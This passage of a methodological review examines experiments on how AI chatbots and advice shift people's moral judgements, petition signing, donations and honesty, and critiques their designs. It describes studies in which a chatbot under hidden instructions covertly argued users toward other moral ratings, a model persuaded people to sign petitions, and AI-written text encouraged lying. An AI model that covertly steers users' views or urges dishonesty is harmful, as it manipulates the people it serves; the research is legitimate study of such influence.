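As planned, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Dropping people after they have read the advice can undo the randomisation. For example, people who disagreed with the advice might have skimmed it and failed the question about it, so those who remained might have been inclined to agree from the start. Like the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the study also had no neutral group to show how far each kind of advice had moved people.

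The advice has changed since then. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024 and asked for a yes or a no. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley in 41.5% of its answers and o1-mini in 99.2%. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o1-mini did so in 40.1% of its answers and declined to respond in another third. Each time a new model comes out, researchers need to check what advice people are getting, even if people's reactions to advice stay the same for years.

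Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain with more ordinary problems. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a slider to mark what the person should do, scored from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the generous one.

In the first experiment, 189 people judged six dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice for each. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher named Frederick Shields. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read generous advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the AI, but the advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

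The second experiment tested whether people discount advice from a chatbot that has already proved useless. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma on their own, then tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or unhelpful. The unhelpful version advised one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the helpful version's advice at 38 and the unhelpful version's at −33. They then saw advice on their original dilemma and answered it again. Landes and colleagues had prepared this advice beforehand and chose at random whether each participant saw a generous or a selfish version.

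Among people who had dealt with the helpful chatbot, generous advice moved answers 6 points towards the generous end and selfish advice moved them 18 points the other way. The 24-point gap between these changes did not differ significantly for people who had dealt with the useless chatbot. Participants apparently judged the advice itself and paid little attention to how helpful the chatbot had been earlier.

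In the third experiment, all 663 participants received selfish advice, with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. The absurd reasons were that laptops can become sentient and might resent a low price. Answers became about 7 points more selfish when the advice contained no reasons, and about 7 points more generous when the reasons were absurd. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong. But based on the published averages, the shift with good reasons was about 10 points, so good reasons may have had a small extra effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

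*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) also found that people can distrust an AI adviser and still follow it. Its 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. By contrast, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found that people agreed less with moral judgements they believed an AI had written. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues assigned the label at random, whereas Garcia and colleagues asked participants to guess who had written each judgement. Participants may have attributed a judgement to a machine because they already disliked the judgement.

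### A chatbot that argues against the first answer

None of these experiments tested whether the new judgements lasted. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked participants for their judgements again two weeks later. They recruited 54 people through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. The remaining 53 had an average age of 23, and 47 completed the follow-up.

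Each participant completed eight rounds, each beginning with a sentence about someone's bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler or a player passing the ball only to friends. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the behaviour was and how much punishment it deserved. People in a pilot study had rated such behaviours near the middle of the scale, which left room for ratings to move in either direction. Participants then talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, speaking aloud and reading its replies. Afterwards they rated the behaviour again, along with how likeable and convincing the chatbot had been.

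In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the event under hidden instructions to push the participant's rating in a particular direction. If the participant rated the behaviour above 5, it raised mitigating points, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to put things right. If the rating was below 5, it raised points such as foreseeable harm or neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot never told participants that it was trying to change their rating. In the other four rounds, it talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

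| What the chatbot did | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a milder judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The second row has fewer people because the other 21 gave no rating below 5 that the chatbot could try to raise. In both directions, the ratings after the chat and two weeks later differed significantly from the initial ratings. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chats changed people's moral values and that the effect strengthened over time. But the further change during the two weeks was not statistically significant, and a rating of a badly behaved teammate is a judgement of one event, which is much narrower than a value.

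The effects on punishment were weaker. Immediately after the chats, punishment ratings had moved slightly more in the chatbot's direction than in the neutral rounds, but two weeks later there was no significant difference. When Teng and colleagues looked at each direction separately, the only significant change was a rise at the follow-up among people the chatbot had urged to be stricter. They suggest the effects were weaker because punishment is a separate kind of judgement and because their instructions to the chatbot concerned only immorality.

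### Regression to the mean

The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Even without persuasion, ratings tend to move in these directions when people answer a second time. This is regression to the mean, in which extreme first measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones without any real change.

Suppose a researcher selects everyone who rated the teacher with the ruler at 8. Some of them do think the behaviour is an 8. Others would normally say 7 but were irritable that day, and a few would normally say 9 but were feeling lenient. Because more people hold views near the middle of the scale than at its ends, the group contains more people who would normally say 7 than people who would normally say 9. When they answer again in a different mood, their average rating falls.

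The expected size of this drift depends on the reliability of the rating, the share of its variation that comes from stable differences and not from passing moods or carelessness. The retest correlation is an estimate of it. If the average and spread are the same both times, then:

expected second rating = mean + reliability × (first rating − mean)

The 47 people who completed the study by Teng and colleagues gave first ratings that averaged 6.06. Teng and colleagues did not report a retest correlation, so the reliability used here, 0.7, is an assumption. It is close to the .66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for dilemmas. The ratings that the chatbot tried to lower averaged 7.48 at first, and for these the formula gives 6.06 + 0.7 × (7.48 − 6.06), or about 7.05. The observed average straight after the chat was 6.98. On this assumption, drift alone would account for 0.43 of the 0.50-point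 fall, and the chatbot for only 0.07.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability:

| Assumed reliability | Expected second rating | Fall without persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 7.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 7.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 6.91 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 6.77 | 0.71 |

The 0.7 reliability figure comes from retests about a week apart. People can remember their answers over five minutes, so the true reliability was probably higher and the drift smaller. A value around 0.7 is more plausible for the two-week rating of 6.81, and would leave about a quarter of a point to attribute to the chatbot. The mean is also uncertain. The neutral rounds began at only 5.58, so if 6.06 is the average for all eight events, the events the chatbot argued about must have averaged about 6.5. With that mean, the expected second rating would be about 7.2.

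The evidence for a shift towards stricter judgements is stronger. Assuming the same mean and reliability, ratings that began at 3.19 should have risen to about 4.05 without persuasion, but they reached 4.44 after the chat and 4.67 two weeks later. This suggests that the chatbot made some judgements stricter, although the result is based on only 26 people.

The average rating in the neutral rounds barely changed, but this doesn't rule out drift. Those rounds included both high and low ratings, so falls among the high ones would have cancelled out rises among the low ones. The proper comparison is with events that the participant also rated high at first but never discussed with the chatbot.

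Teng and colleagues made this comparison in a supplementary analysis, and they say it rules out regression to the mean. Over the five-minute chat, high ratings fell significantly when the chatbot argued against them but not in the neutral rounds, and the difference between the two was just significant (p = .045). The corresponding result for low ratings was clearer (p = .008). This is reasonable evidence that the chats had some immediate effect.

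The analysis is less convincing about the next two weeks, for which Teng and colleagues compared the second rating with the third. High ratings in the neutral rounds fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. Suppose both sets began at 7.5, and the chatbot's set then went to 7.0 and 6.8 while the neutral set went to 7.4 and 6.9. The gap would have shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1, so three quarters of the effect would have disappeared by the follow-up, even though the chatbot's set never rose. Comparing the first rating with the third would show whether this happened. Teng and colleagues did not report that comparison, though they could make it from the data they already have.

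Their overall measure of persuasion has a similar problem. When the chatbot had argued about an event, they counted any change in the direction it argued for as positive. In the neutral rounds, they counted any rise as positive. Someone might rate an event 8 and later, for no particular reason, 7. This change would score +0.125 if the chatbot had argued for leniency, but −0.125 in a neutral round. Random drift towards the middle therefore adds to the persuasion score when the chatbot has argued, but largely cancels out in the neutral rounds.

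Regression to the mean may also help explain the weak results for punishment. The first immorality rating determined which way the chatbot argued, so the events in each direction were selected for extreme immorality ratings. Their punishment ratings were less extreme, so regression to the mean would shift them less.

Choosing at random whether the chatbot argues for leniency or strictness would solve this problem. A computer could make the choice after each first rating, whatever the rating was. High ratings would then drift down equally in both groups, so subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove the drift. Adding some neutral chats would show the effect of arguing in each direction separately. The table gives invented results for events with a first rating of 7.48.

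| What the chatbot did | First rating | Two weeks later | Change | Effect compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a milder judgement | 7.48 | 6.75 | −0.73 | −0.30 |
| Talked about something else | 7.48 | 7.05 | −0.43 | – |
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 7.48 | 7.25 | −0.23 | +0.20 |

In this example, the chatbot makes people stricter even though their ratings fall. Without the other two groups, researchers would conclude that the chatbot's arguments had backfired. Landes and colleagues chose the direction of the advice at random in their second experiment, so regression to the mean cannot have produced the 24-point gap between generous and selfish advice.

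### Answers meant to please or impress

Random assignment does not remove demand effects, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers expect. The participants in Hong Kong rated an event, discussed it with a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. Many could have guessed that the study was about whether the chatbot would change their minds, and some may have changed their ratings to be helpful.

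De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed a way to estimate how much participants' guesses about what a study expects could shift their answers. The researcher tells some participants that the study expects one result and tells others that it expects the opposite. If these explicit hints change answers only a little, the vaguer hints in an ordinary study probably change them even less. The average answer without this influence should lie between the averages of the two groups.

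In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, De Quidt and colleagues tested how much telling participants what the researchers expected or wanted changed their behaviour on 11 standard tasks from economics. The weak version told participants that the researchers expected people who saw the instructions to give, work or invest more (or less) than they normally would. The gap between those told "more" and those told "less" averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The strong version told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour by giving more (or less), and the gap grew to 0.6. De Quidt and colleagues believe that the weak version is enough for most studies.

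The same method can put limits on the difference between two groups. The lowest plausible effect is the average answer of treated participants who were told that low answers were expected, minus the average answer of comparison participants who were told the opposite. Reversing the hints gives the highest plausible effect. In one experiment, payment for performance raised effort by 0.69 standard deviations. Weak hints gave limits of 0.67 and 0.75, and strong hints gave limits of 0.23 and 1.21. Both lower limits are above zero, so participants' eagerness to please could not have produced the whole effect.

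None of the 11 tasks involved moral ratings, but some of the tasks about how people treat others were among the most sensitive to hints. Weak hints made hardly any difference to how hard people worked, but they changed how much people gave a stranger by 0.24 standard deviations and how much they returned to someone who had trusted them with money by 0.29. Even an average response of 0.13 in each group would put a range 0.26 wide around an estimated effect, which is as large as the effect on repair intentions in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

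Researchers can find these limits without recruiting more participants. De Quidt and colleagues found that repeating a question at the end of a study, this time with a hint, gave similar results to using separate groups. For example, after the final question about apologising, a researcher could tell half the participants that people who talk to this assistant usually become less willing to apologise, and the other half that they usually become more willing, then ask the question again. The researcher would then have to correct whichever statement was untrue.

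Another safeguard is to mislead participants about the study's purpose. Landes and colleagues told participants that their ratings of AdviceAI's replies would help improve it, which drew attention away from the participants' own answers. Their third experiment provides some evidence against simple compliance, because absurd reasons moved participants in the opposite direction from the advice. Participants who were only trying to show that the advice worked should not have moved that way.

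People may also give answers they consider moral or respectable in order to look good, whatever they think the researchers hope to find. This is called socially desirable answering. A participant who doesn't intend to ring the friend may still tick 6 out of 7 for willingness to apologise. If everyone exaggerates by a point, the difference between two groups stays the same, unless many answers reach the top of the scale.

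A harder problem is that the conversation may change how much people exaggerate. An assistant that approves of putting one's own needs first may leave a user just as unwilling to apologise but less embarrassed to admit it. The user would then give a lower rating than the comparison group because they answered more honestly. Letting people answer privately helps a little. Teng and colleagues used an experimenter who could not understand Chinese, the language of the chats, so that participants would feel free to talk. Researchers can also ask what most people would do in the same position, although the answer then depends partly on what participants think of other people. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 79% of participants considered themselves more ethical than the others.

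### Did people know they were being influenced?

Teng and colleagues' ratings don't establish their conclusion that participants were unaware of the persuasive chatbot's attempt to influence them. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but a real difference may not be statistically significant among 53 people, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a chatbot discussing cats and dogs. More importantly, someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it and think it has a point. People's opinions of an adviser also don't show how much it has influenced them. Landes and colleagues found that people could rate an adviser poorly and still follow its advice.

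Krügel and colleagues asked participants directly whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Eighty percent said yes. But those who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have favoured it without the advice. If participants had been right about themselves, these answers should not have depended on which advice they read. Some may have wanted to seem independent-minded, but as a group they underestimated the influence of the advice. They were more willing to see its influence on others, as only 67% thought that other participants would have made the same judgement without it.

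Krügel and colleagues measured whether participants noticed that their minds had changed, but not whether they noticed an attempt to change them. Teng and colleagues could have measured the latter by asking participants whether the chatbot had been pushing them to judge each event more strictly or more leniently. If the direction was random, participants who had noticed nothing would be right about half the time. The question would have to come after the two-week follow-up, because it would reveal what the study was about.

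## Observing what people do

To study conduct as well as judgements and intentions, researchers need to record an act, preferably one that requires participants to give up money, time or effort. An act that stands in for a disposition is called a behavioural proxy. The letters that Cheng and colleagues collected were a proxy that required little of participants, since nobody had to send them. Other teams have invited people to give away part of a bonus, sign a real petition or do dull work for a charity, and have given them chances to cheat that nobody could detect.

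### Donations, petitions and dull work

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked for about seven minutes to an AI model that had hidden instructions to get them to sign a real petition. One petition asked the government to let asylum seekers work, and another called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers then recorded what people in both groups did.

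| Act | Rules | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | Open a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Donating | Give the organisation any part of a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 | +£0.08 | Not measured |
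| Dull work | Click the screen up to 100 times, earning the organisation £0.03 a click | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |
| Choosing the charity | Direct money to the organisation or to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |

The effects on signing are large. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions, some with face-to-face canvassers, and found smaller effects in many of them. Participants are unlikely to have signed absent-mindedly, because signing took several steps. But the model had spent seven minutes prompting them to sign. An assistant that only flatters its user doesn't prompt any particular action, so its effect on conduct could be much smaller.

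The effects on generosity were modest. The extra clicks earned the organisation about 7 pence per person, and the result was not statistically significant once the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. Choosing between charities costs participants nothing, because the money goes to a good cause either way. The 11.3-point effect therefore shows a preference for one cause over another, and interpreting it as generosity would greatly overestimate what the conversations did.

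### Games with a stranger

Economists study how people treat one another in simplified situations called games. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, used standard versions with £10 at stake. Participants played seven games and received their earnings from one chosen at random, so they had a reason to take every game seriously.

In the *dictator game*, one player divides £10 between themselves and an anonymous stranger, who must accept the split. In the *trust game*, the first player can send any part of £10 to the second, the researchers triple it, and the second player decides how much to return. A first player who sends all £10 gives the second £30, and may get back half of it or nothing. The amount sent indicates trust, and the amount returned indicates trustworthiness.

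The *public goods game* has four players, who each decide how much of £10 to put in a common pot. The researchers double the pot and share it out equally. Each pound a player puts in returns only 50 pence to that player but gives the other three £1.50 between them. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse.

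Small changes to the rules can make selfishness easier to excuse. In Conlon and Schwardmann's dictator game, a stranger received double whatever the participant sent, but there was a 10% chance that the money would be lost. Participants could cite that risk as a reason to keep everything. Maier and colleagues chose to study donations partly because they suspect that language models are good at supplying such excuses.

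### Cheating that shows only in a group

Few people will cheat while a researcher watches. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes how the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi avoided this problem. Their participants rolled a die in private, reported the number and received that many units of money, except that a six paid nothing. The researchers could not know what any one person had rolled, but they could detect cheating across the group because they knew how often each number should come up.

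Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, used a version in which each point was worth 50 pence, so a six paid £3. They included 1,817 people and paid one in ten of them for the task. Before reporting their number, most participants read a short text encouraging them to be honest or to lie. Other participants wrote some of the texts, and GPT-J, an early open language model further trained on the human-written texts, generated the rest.

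If everyone is honest, the average report should be (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5. People who read no advice averaged 3.98, so some of them must have cheated. To estimate how many, suppose that a share q of the group reports a six whatever the die shows and everyone else is honest. Then:

average report = 3.5 × (1 − q) + 6 × q = 3.5 + 2.5q

An average of 3.98 gives q = 0.48 / 2.5, or about 19%. Under the same assumption, the share of sixes should then be 1/6 + (5/6)q, or about 33%. Only 20.7% of the reports were sixes, which implies a q of only about 5%, so the assumption is wrong. Many people must have told smaller lies, such as turning a 2 into a 4 or a 5, perhaps because a six looked suspicious or felt too greedy.

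| Group | Average report | Share of sixes | q from the average | q from the sixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| No advice | 3.98 | 20.7% | 19% | 5% |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 | 21.9% | 20% | 6% |
| AI advice to lie | 4.59 | 32.4% | 44% | 19% |

The table gives the results for people who did not know whether a person or an AI had written their advice. Even among people the AI had advised to lie, about half of those who reported a six had probably rolled one (16.7 out of 32.4). The method also needs a large group. The average of 200 honest rolls will fall between 3.26 and 3.74 in 95% of cases, so 3.98 is good evidence of cheating. With 20 rolls the range is 2.75 to 4.25, so an average of 3.98 would be consistent with honest reporting.

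The AI's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points (d of about 0.4), while its advice to be honest had no detectable effect compared with no advice (95% confidence interval −0.28 to +0.31). People without advice were already cheating, and a return to full honesty would have required a fall of 0.48, which is outside that interval. Human advice had similar effects, and so did AI advice when participants knew it came from an AI. One possible explanation for the difference is that everyone already knows the case for honesty, whereas advice to lie supplies a justification. People who had read advice to lie did rate lying as more justifiable, at 41 out of 100 compared with 28 among those who had read advice to be honest.

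The texts were much less sophisticated than what a current assistant could write, and participants could not reply to them. The advice was also about the same act that Leib and colleagues measured, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would make anyone less honest in other matters. Participants also had little money to gain by lying. Someone who always reported a six would gain £1.25 on average over an honest participant, or about 12 pence after accounting for the one-in-ten chance of being paid.

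### Opinions and acts can move separately

People's stated views help predict what they will do. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants stated which way they leaned before each decision, and no money depended on their answer. Among those who did not talk to an AI, people with opposite leanings still made significantly different choices in 29 of the 30 tasks. On average, their choices differed by about one standard deviation.

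The conversations that change opinions most may not be the ones that change behaviour most. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how much each version of their conversation increased support for the petition and how much it increased signing. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three types of conversation, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight versions in the second, one for each persuasion strategy, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was significantly different from zero. The researchers had preregistered this analysis only for the second experiment.

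Although thousands of people took part, these correlations are based on only 15 data points in the first experiment and 8 in the second. Their approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79. The experiments could therefore have missed a strong relationship, especially the second, where a correlation had to exceed 0.71 to be significant. Sampling error makes a relationship even harder to detect because it usually pulls correlations towards zero. Each version in the first experiment had about 430 participants, so chance alone could easily have moved its signing rate by 2 points. The results still make a near-perfect positive correlation between the effects on opinions and signing unlikely, at least in the first experiment.

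Comparing strategies gives better evidence that opinions and actions can change separately. In the first experiment, instructing the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

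None of this shows whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. Suppose one assistant changes the minds of 10 users in every 100, another changes the minds of 30, and each produces 20 extra signatures. Changing more minds did not produce more signatures, so a comparison between versions would show no correlation. But the first assistant's extra signatures could have come from all 10 people whose minds it changed and 10 others who already agreed with the petition, while the second's could all have come from people whose minds it changed.

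In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found signs that the conversations affected opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and affected signing mainly among those who already had. This suggests a gap in research on quarrels. A user who is already sure of being right in a quarrel with a friend might, after talking to a flattering assistant, send the friend an angry message without changing their answers on any rating scale.

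Other measures of opinion can also mislead. In Maier and colleagues' donation study, participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than human advice (d = 0.91) but gave similar amounts after either, probably because the suggested sums were similar. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic assistant made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, but did not push those choices further apart.

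In the petition findings, average support and average signing both rose, so a questionnaire would have correctly shown the direction of the effect. But a developer who used it to pick the least influential of the eight versions could easily have picked the wrong one.

### Towards the AI, through the AI, and after the AI

People may treat an AI worse than they would treat a person, and they may behave differently when an AI is making decisions on someone's behalf. Neither means that there is a carry-over effect, where people treat a third person worse after talking to an AI. If the user who cancelled on the birthday dinner is rude to a chatbot, that rudeness doesn't harm the friend.

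Many studies have examined how people behave towards machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present. It also cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. But in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people's cooperation in a group depended on how the group behaved, not on whether one member was labelled an AI. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation.

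In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI acts for someone. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games in pairs, and the rest tried to tell AI decisions from human ones. ChatGPT could take over one player's decisions, either at random or because the player had delegated them. Both players received the resulting earnings, so treating the AI badly meant taking money from a person.

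When players knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, 62% were willing to trust it with money, compared with 74% when the partner decided in person. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%. An index of how much people's choices contributed to both players' earnings fell from 0.69 to 0.65, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. If players could not tell who was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a human, although they expected others to delegate. One weakness is that players answered for a human partner and for ChatGPT side by side, so some may have felt that the answers ought to differ.

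Delegation can also change the conduct of the person who delegates. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. People asked for cheating more often when they could do so without telling the machine precisely what to do. The experiment measured dishonesty through an AI and does not show that anyone became less honest when acting without one.

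The best experimental evidence of carry-over comes from Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*. In two studies, 4,171 American adults played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told half of them that their partner was a bot and half that it was a person, but in both cases the partner was a simple program. It always cooperated, never cooperated, chose at random or copied the participant's last move (tit for tat). Participants then played another ten rounds with a new partner, who was a real person.

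Those who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the new person. Their odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of refusing) were 0.48 times the other group's in the first study and 0.74 times in the second. Someone who would otherwise have cooperated 60% of the time would cooperate about 42% of the time in the first study and 53% in the second.

The second study's smaller effect is more credible. In the first study, the new partner always came from the same experimental condition, so two people who had just faced an uncooperative bot could discourage each other further. Participants who had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that the new partner wasn't real. In the second study, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of condition, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

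The first partner's behaviour also affected how people treated the next one. In the second study, people whose first partner had played tit for tat had almost twice the odds of cooperating with the new person compared with those whose first partner had chosen at random. This benefit faded by about the fifth round. People whose first partner had never cooperated started normally but were cooperating less by the fourth round. These effects were about as strong after a bot as after a supposed human.

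Harrell and Traeger adjusted their results for how much each participant had cooperated in the first ten rounds. Since the bot label had already reduced that cooperation, the adjustment probably makes the carry-over effect look smaller than it was. A more serious limitation is that everyone had a first partner, so it is unclear whether playing with a bot made people less cooperative or playing with a supposed person made them more so. The bots also exchanged no words with anyone.

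*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that used conversation, with 1,261 people. Participants spent two and a half minutes working with GPT-4 on a funny caption for a photo. The researchers presented GPT-4 either as an AI or as a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption by another supposed participant, Taylor, from 1 to 10. Those who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings (d between 0.21 and 0.24), even when they believed that Taylor would never see them. Because every participant had a partner, the difference might come from warmth towards Alex rather than from an effect of the AI. The outcome was also an immediate rating, and rating a joke harshly is much less serious than mistreating someone.

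Being treated badly by an AI may have a different effect. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) found, in four experiments with 2,425 people, that those given an unfair share by an AI were later less likely to punish unfair humans than those treated unfairly by a human. They blamed the AI less than the others blamed the human, and this seems to have made them less inclined to punish wrongdoing in general. The effect held even when the unfair treatment and the later decision took place in different contexts. Zhang and colleagues count punishing a wrongdoer as prosocial because it upholds fairness, but in a quarrel between friends, being less ready to punish could be an improvement.

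None of these researchers measured how people treated others after asking an AI for advice about a quarrel. An experimenter could have some participants talk to an assistant about a real quarrel with a friend and others talk to it about a holiday, then have everyone play a trust game with a stranger. Asking the friend a week later whether either of them had apologised would be better still, though much harder to arrange.

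### Do the games predict anything?

A trust game is informative about daily life only if how people play is related to how they behave elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested this by studying the same people on three days of one week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done 20 kinds of helpful act, such as carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played the games. On the third, as they left the laboratory, each encountered one of five situations in which they could give money or help someone. The games poorly explained both the past acts and what people did outside the laboratory. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), repeats this conclusion.

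Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also reviewed earlier research of this kind. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that only 39.7% of the correlations between games and outside behaviour in that review were statistically significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 means that differences in how people play account for about 2% of the differences in how they behave elsewhere.

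Behavior in games correlates weakly with behavior outside the laboratory partly because the comparison is between two single acts. Whether someone gives to a collector on a particular afternoon depends on whether they are late, tired or short of change. If we assume, for illustration, that a game and an act outside the laboratory each have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.14 would correspond to an underlying correlation of 0.28, which is still low.

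Wang and Navarro-Martinez tried to improve the prediction by making the dictator game more like a real request for money. In three experiments, students played different versions of the game. A few days later, they received €15 for taking part, in notes and coins that let them give any amount. As each student crossed a university square, a woman with a collection bucket asked for a donation to a charity. Standard versions of the game predicted these donations poorly. The correlation rose sharply as the researchers changed the game so that the recipient was in real need, participants had earned the money and the request was made face to face.

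The same changes did not help predict whether the students later clicked a link about volunteering, so a proxy that works for one kind of helping may fail for another. Researchers studying apologies would learn more from observing a message to the friend than a gift to a stranger.

These low correlations are a strong reason not to call someone selfish on the basis of one dictator game, but they matter less for a randomised comparison of averages. A conversation could make people slightly less generous both in the game and on the street, even if the people who gave most in one were not those who gave most in the other. Showing that it did would need separate evidence, because a conversation could also change only how people play the game.

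The sums are usually small, and the money comes from the experimenter. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the bonus. With bonuses of £2 or £4, the conversations raised donations by 12 pence, or about 4% of the average bonus, close to the 4.9% they found across all sizes. The result doesn't seem to depend on the bonus being tiny, but £4 is still little to lose. A large lottery prize doesn't necessarily raise the stakes. If one of the roughly 420 decision-makers in the study by Maier and colleagues was drawn at random to win a single £97 prize, promising £30 of it cost each of them about 7 pence on average.

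Money that participants have just received from a researcher may also feel less like their own. Wang and Navarro-Martinez cite earlier experiments in which people's giving depended on whether they had earned the money. Researchers can have participants earn it through a task first, as Wang and Navarro-Martinez did with some of theirs.

Real money does not remove demand effects either. In experiments by De Quidt and colleagues, weak hints changed gifts to a stranger about as much as the AI label changed ratings in the experiments by Tey and colleagues.

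### Measuring several acts at once

Every proxy has flaws, so a sensible study uses several with different ones. If a conversation reduces donations, cooperation and honest reporting, a change in a general disposition becomes more plausible, because no single quirk of a lottery or a game could explain all three. If only donations fall, the assistant may have said something discouraging about the charity.

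Combining the measures also makes a general effect easier to detect. Dvorak and colleagues did this by putting the decisions in their five games on a common scale and averaging them, following a plan they had preregistered. Suppose a conversation affects each of k measures by the same d, and every pair of measures has a correlation of r. The effect on their average is then:

d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

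If a conversation changes each of five measures by 0.2 standard deviations, and the correlation between measures is 0.14, the effect on their average is 0.36 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 120 people in each group, instead of about 390 with a single measure. If the conversation changed only one of the five measures by 0.2, the effect on the average would be 0.07. Researchers should therefore also report the result for each measure, because the average can hide an effect.

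Testing every measure separately brings back the risk that one will appear significant by chance. Dvorak and colleagues corrected for this with the *Holm–Bonferroni method*, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues used the more lenient *Benjamini–Hochberg method*, as did Tey and colleagues. It is designed to keep false positives to an average of 5% of the results declared significant. The table applies both methods to five invented results, ordered by p-value.

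| Outcome | p-value | Holm–Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair intention | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Message to the friend | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Donation | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Trust game | 0.035 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| Die roll | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

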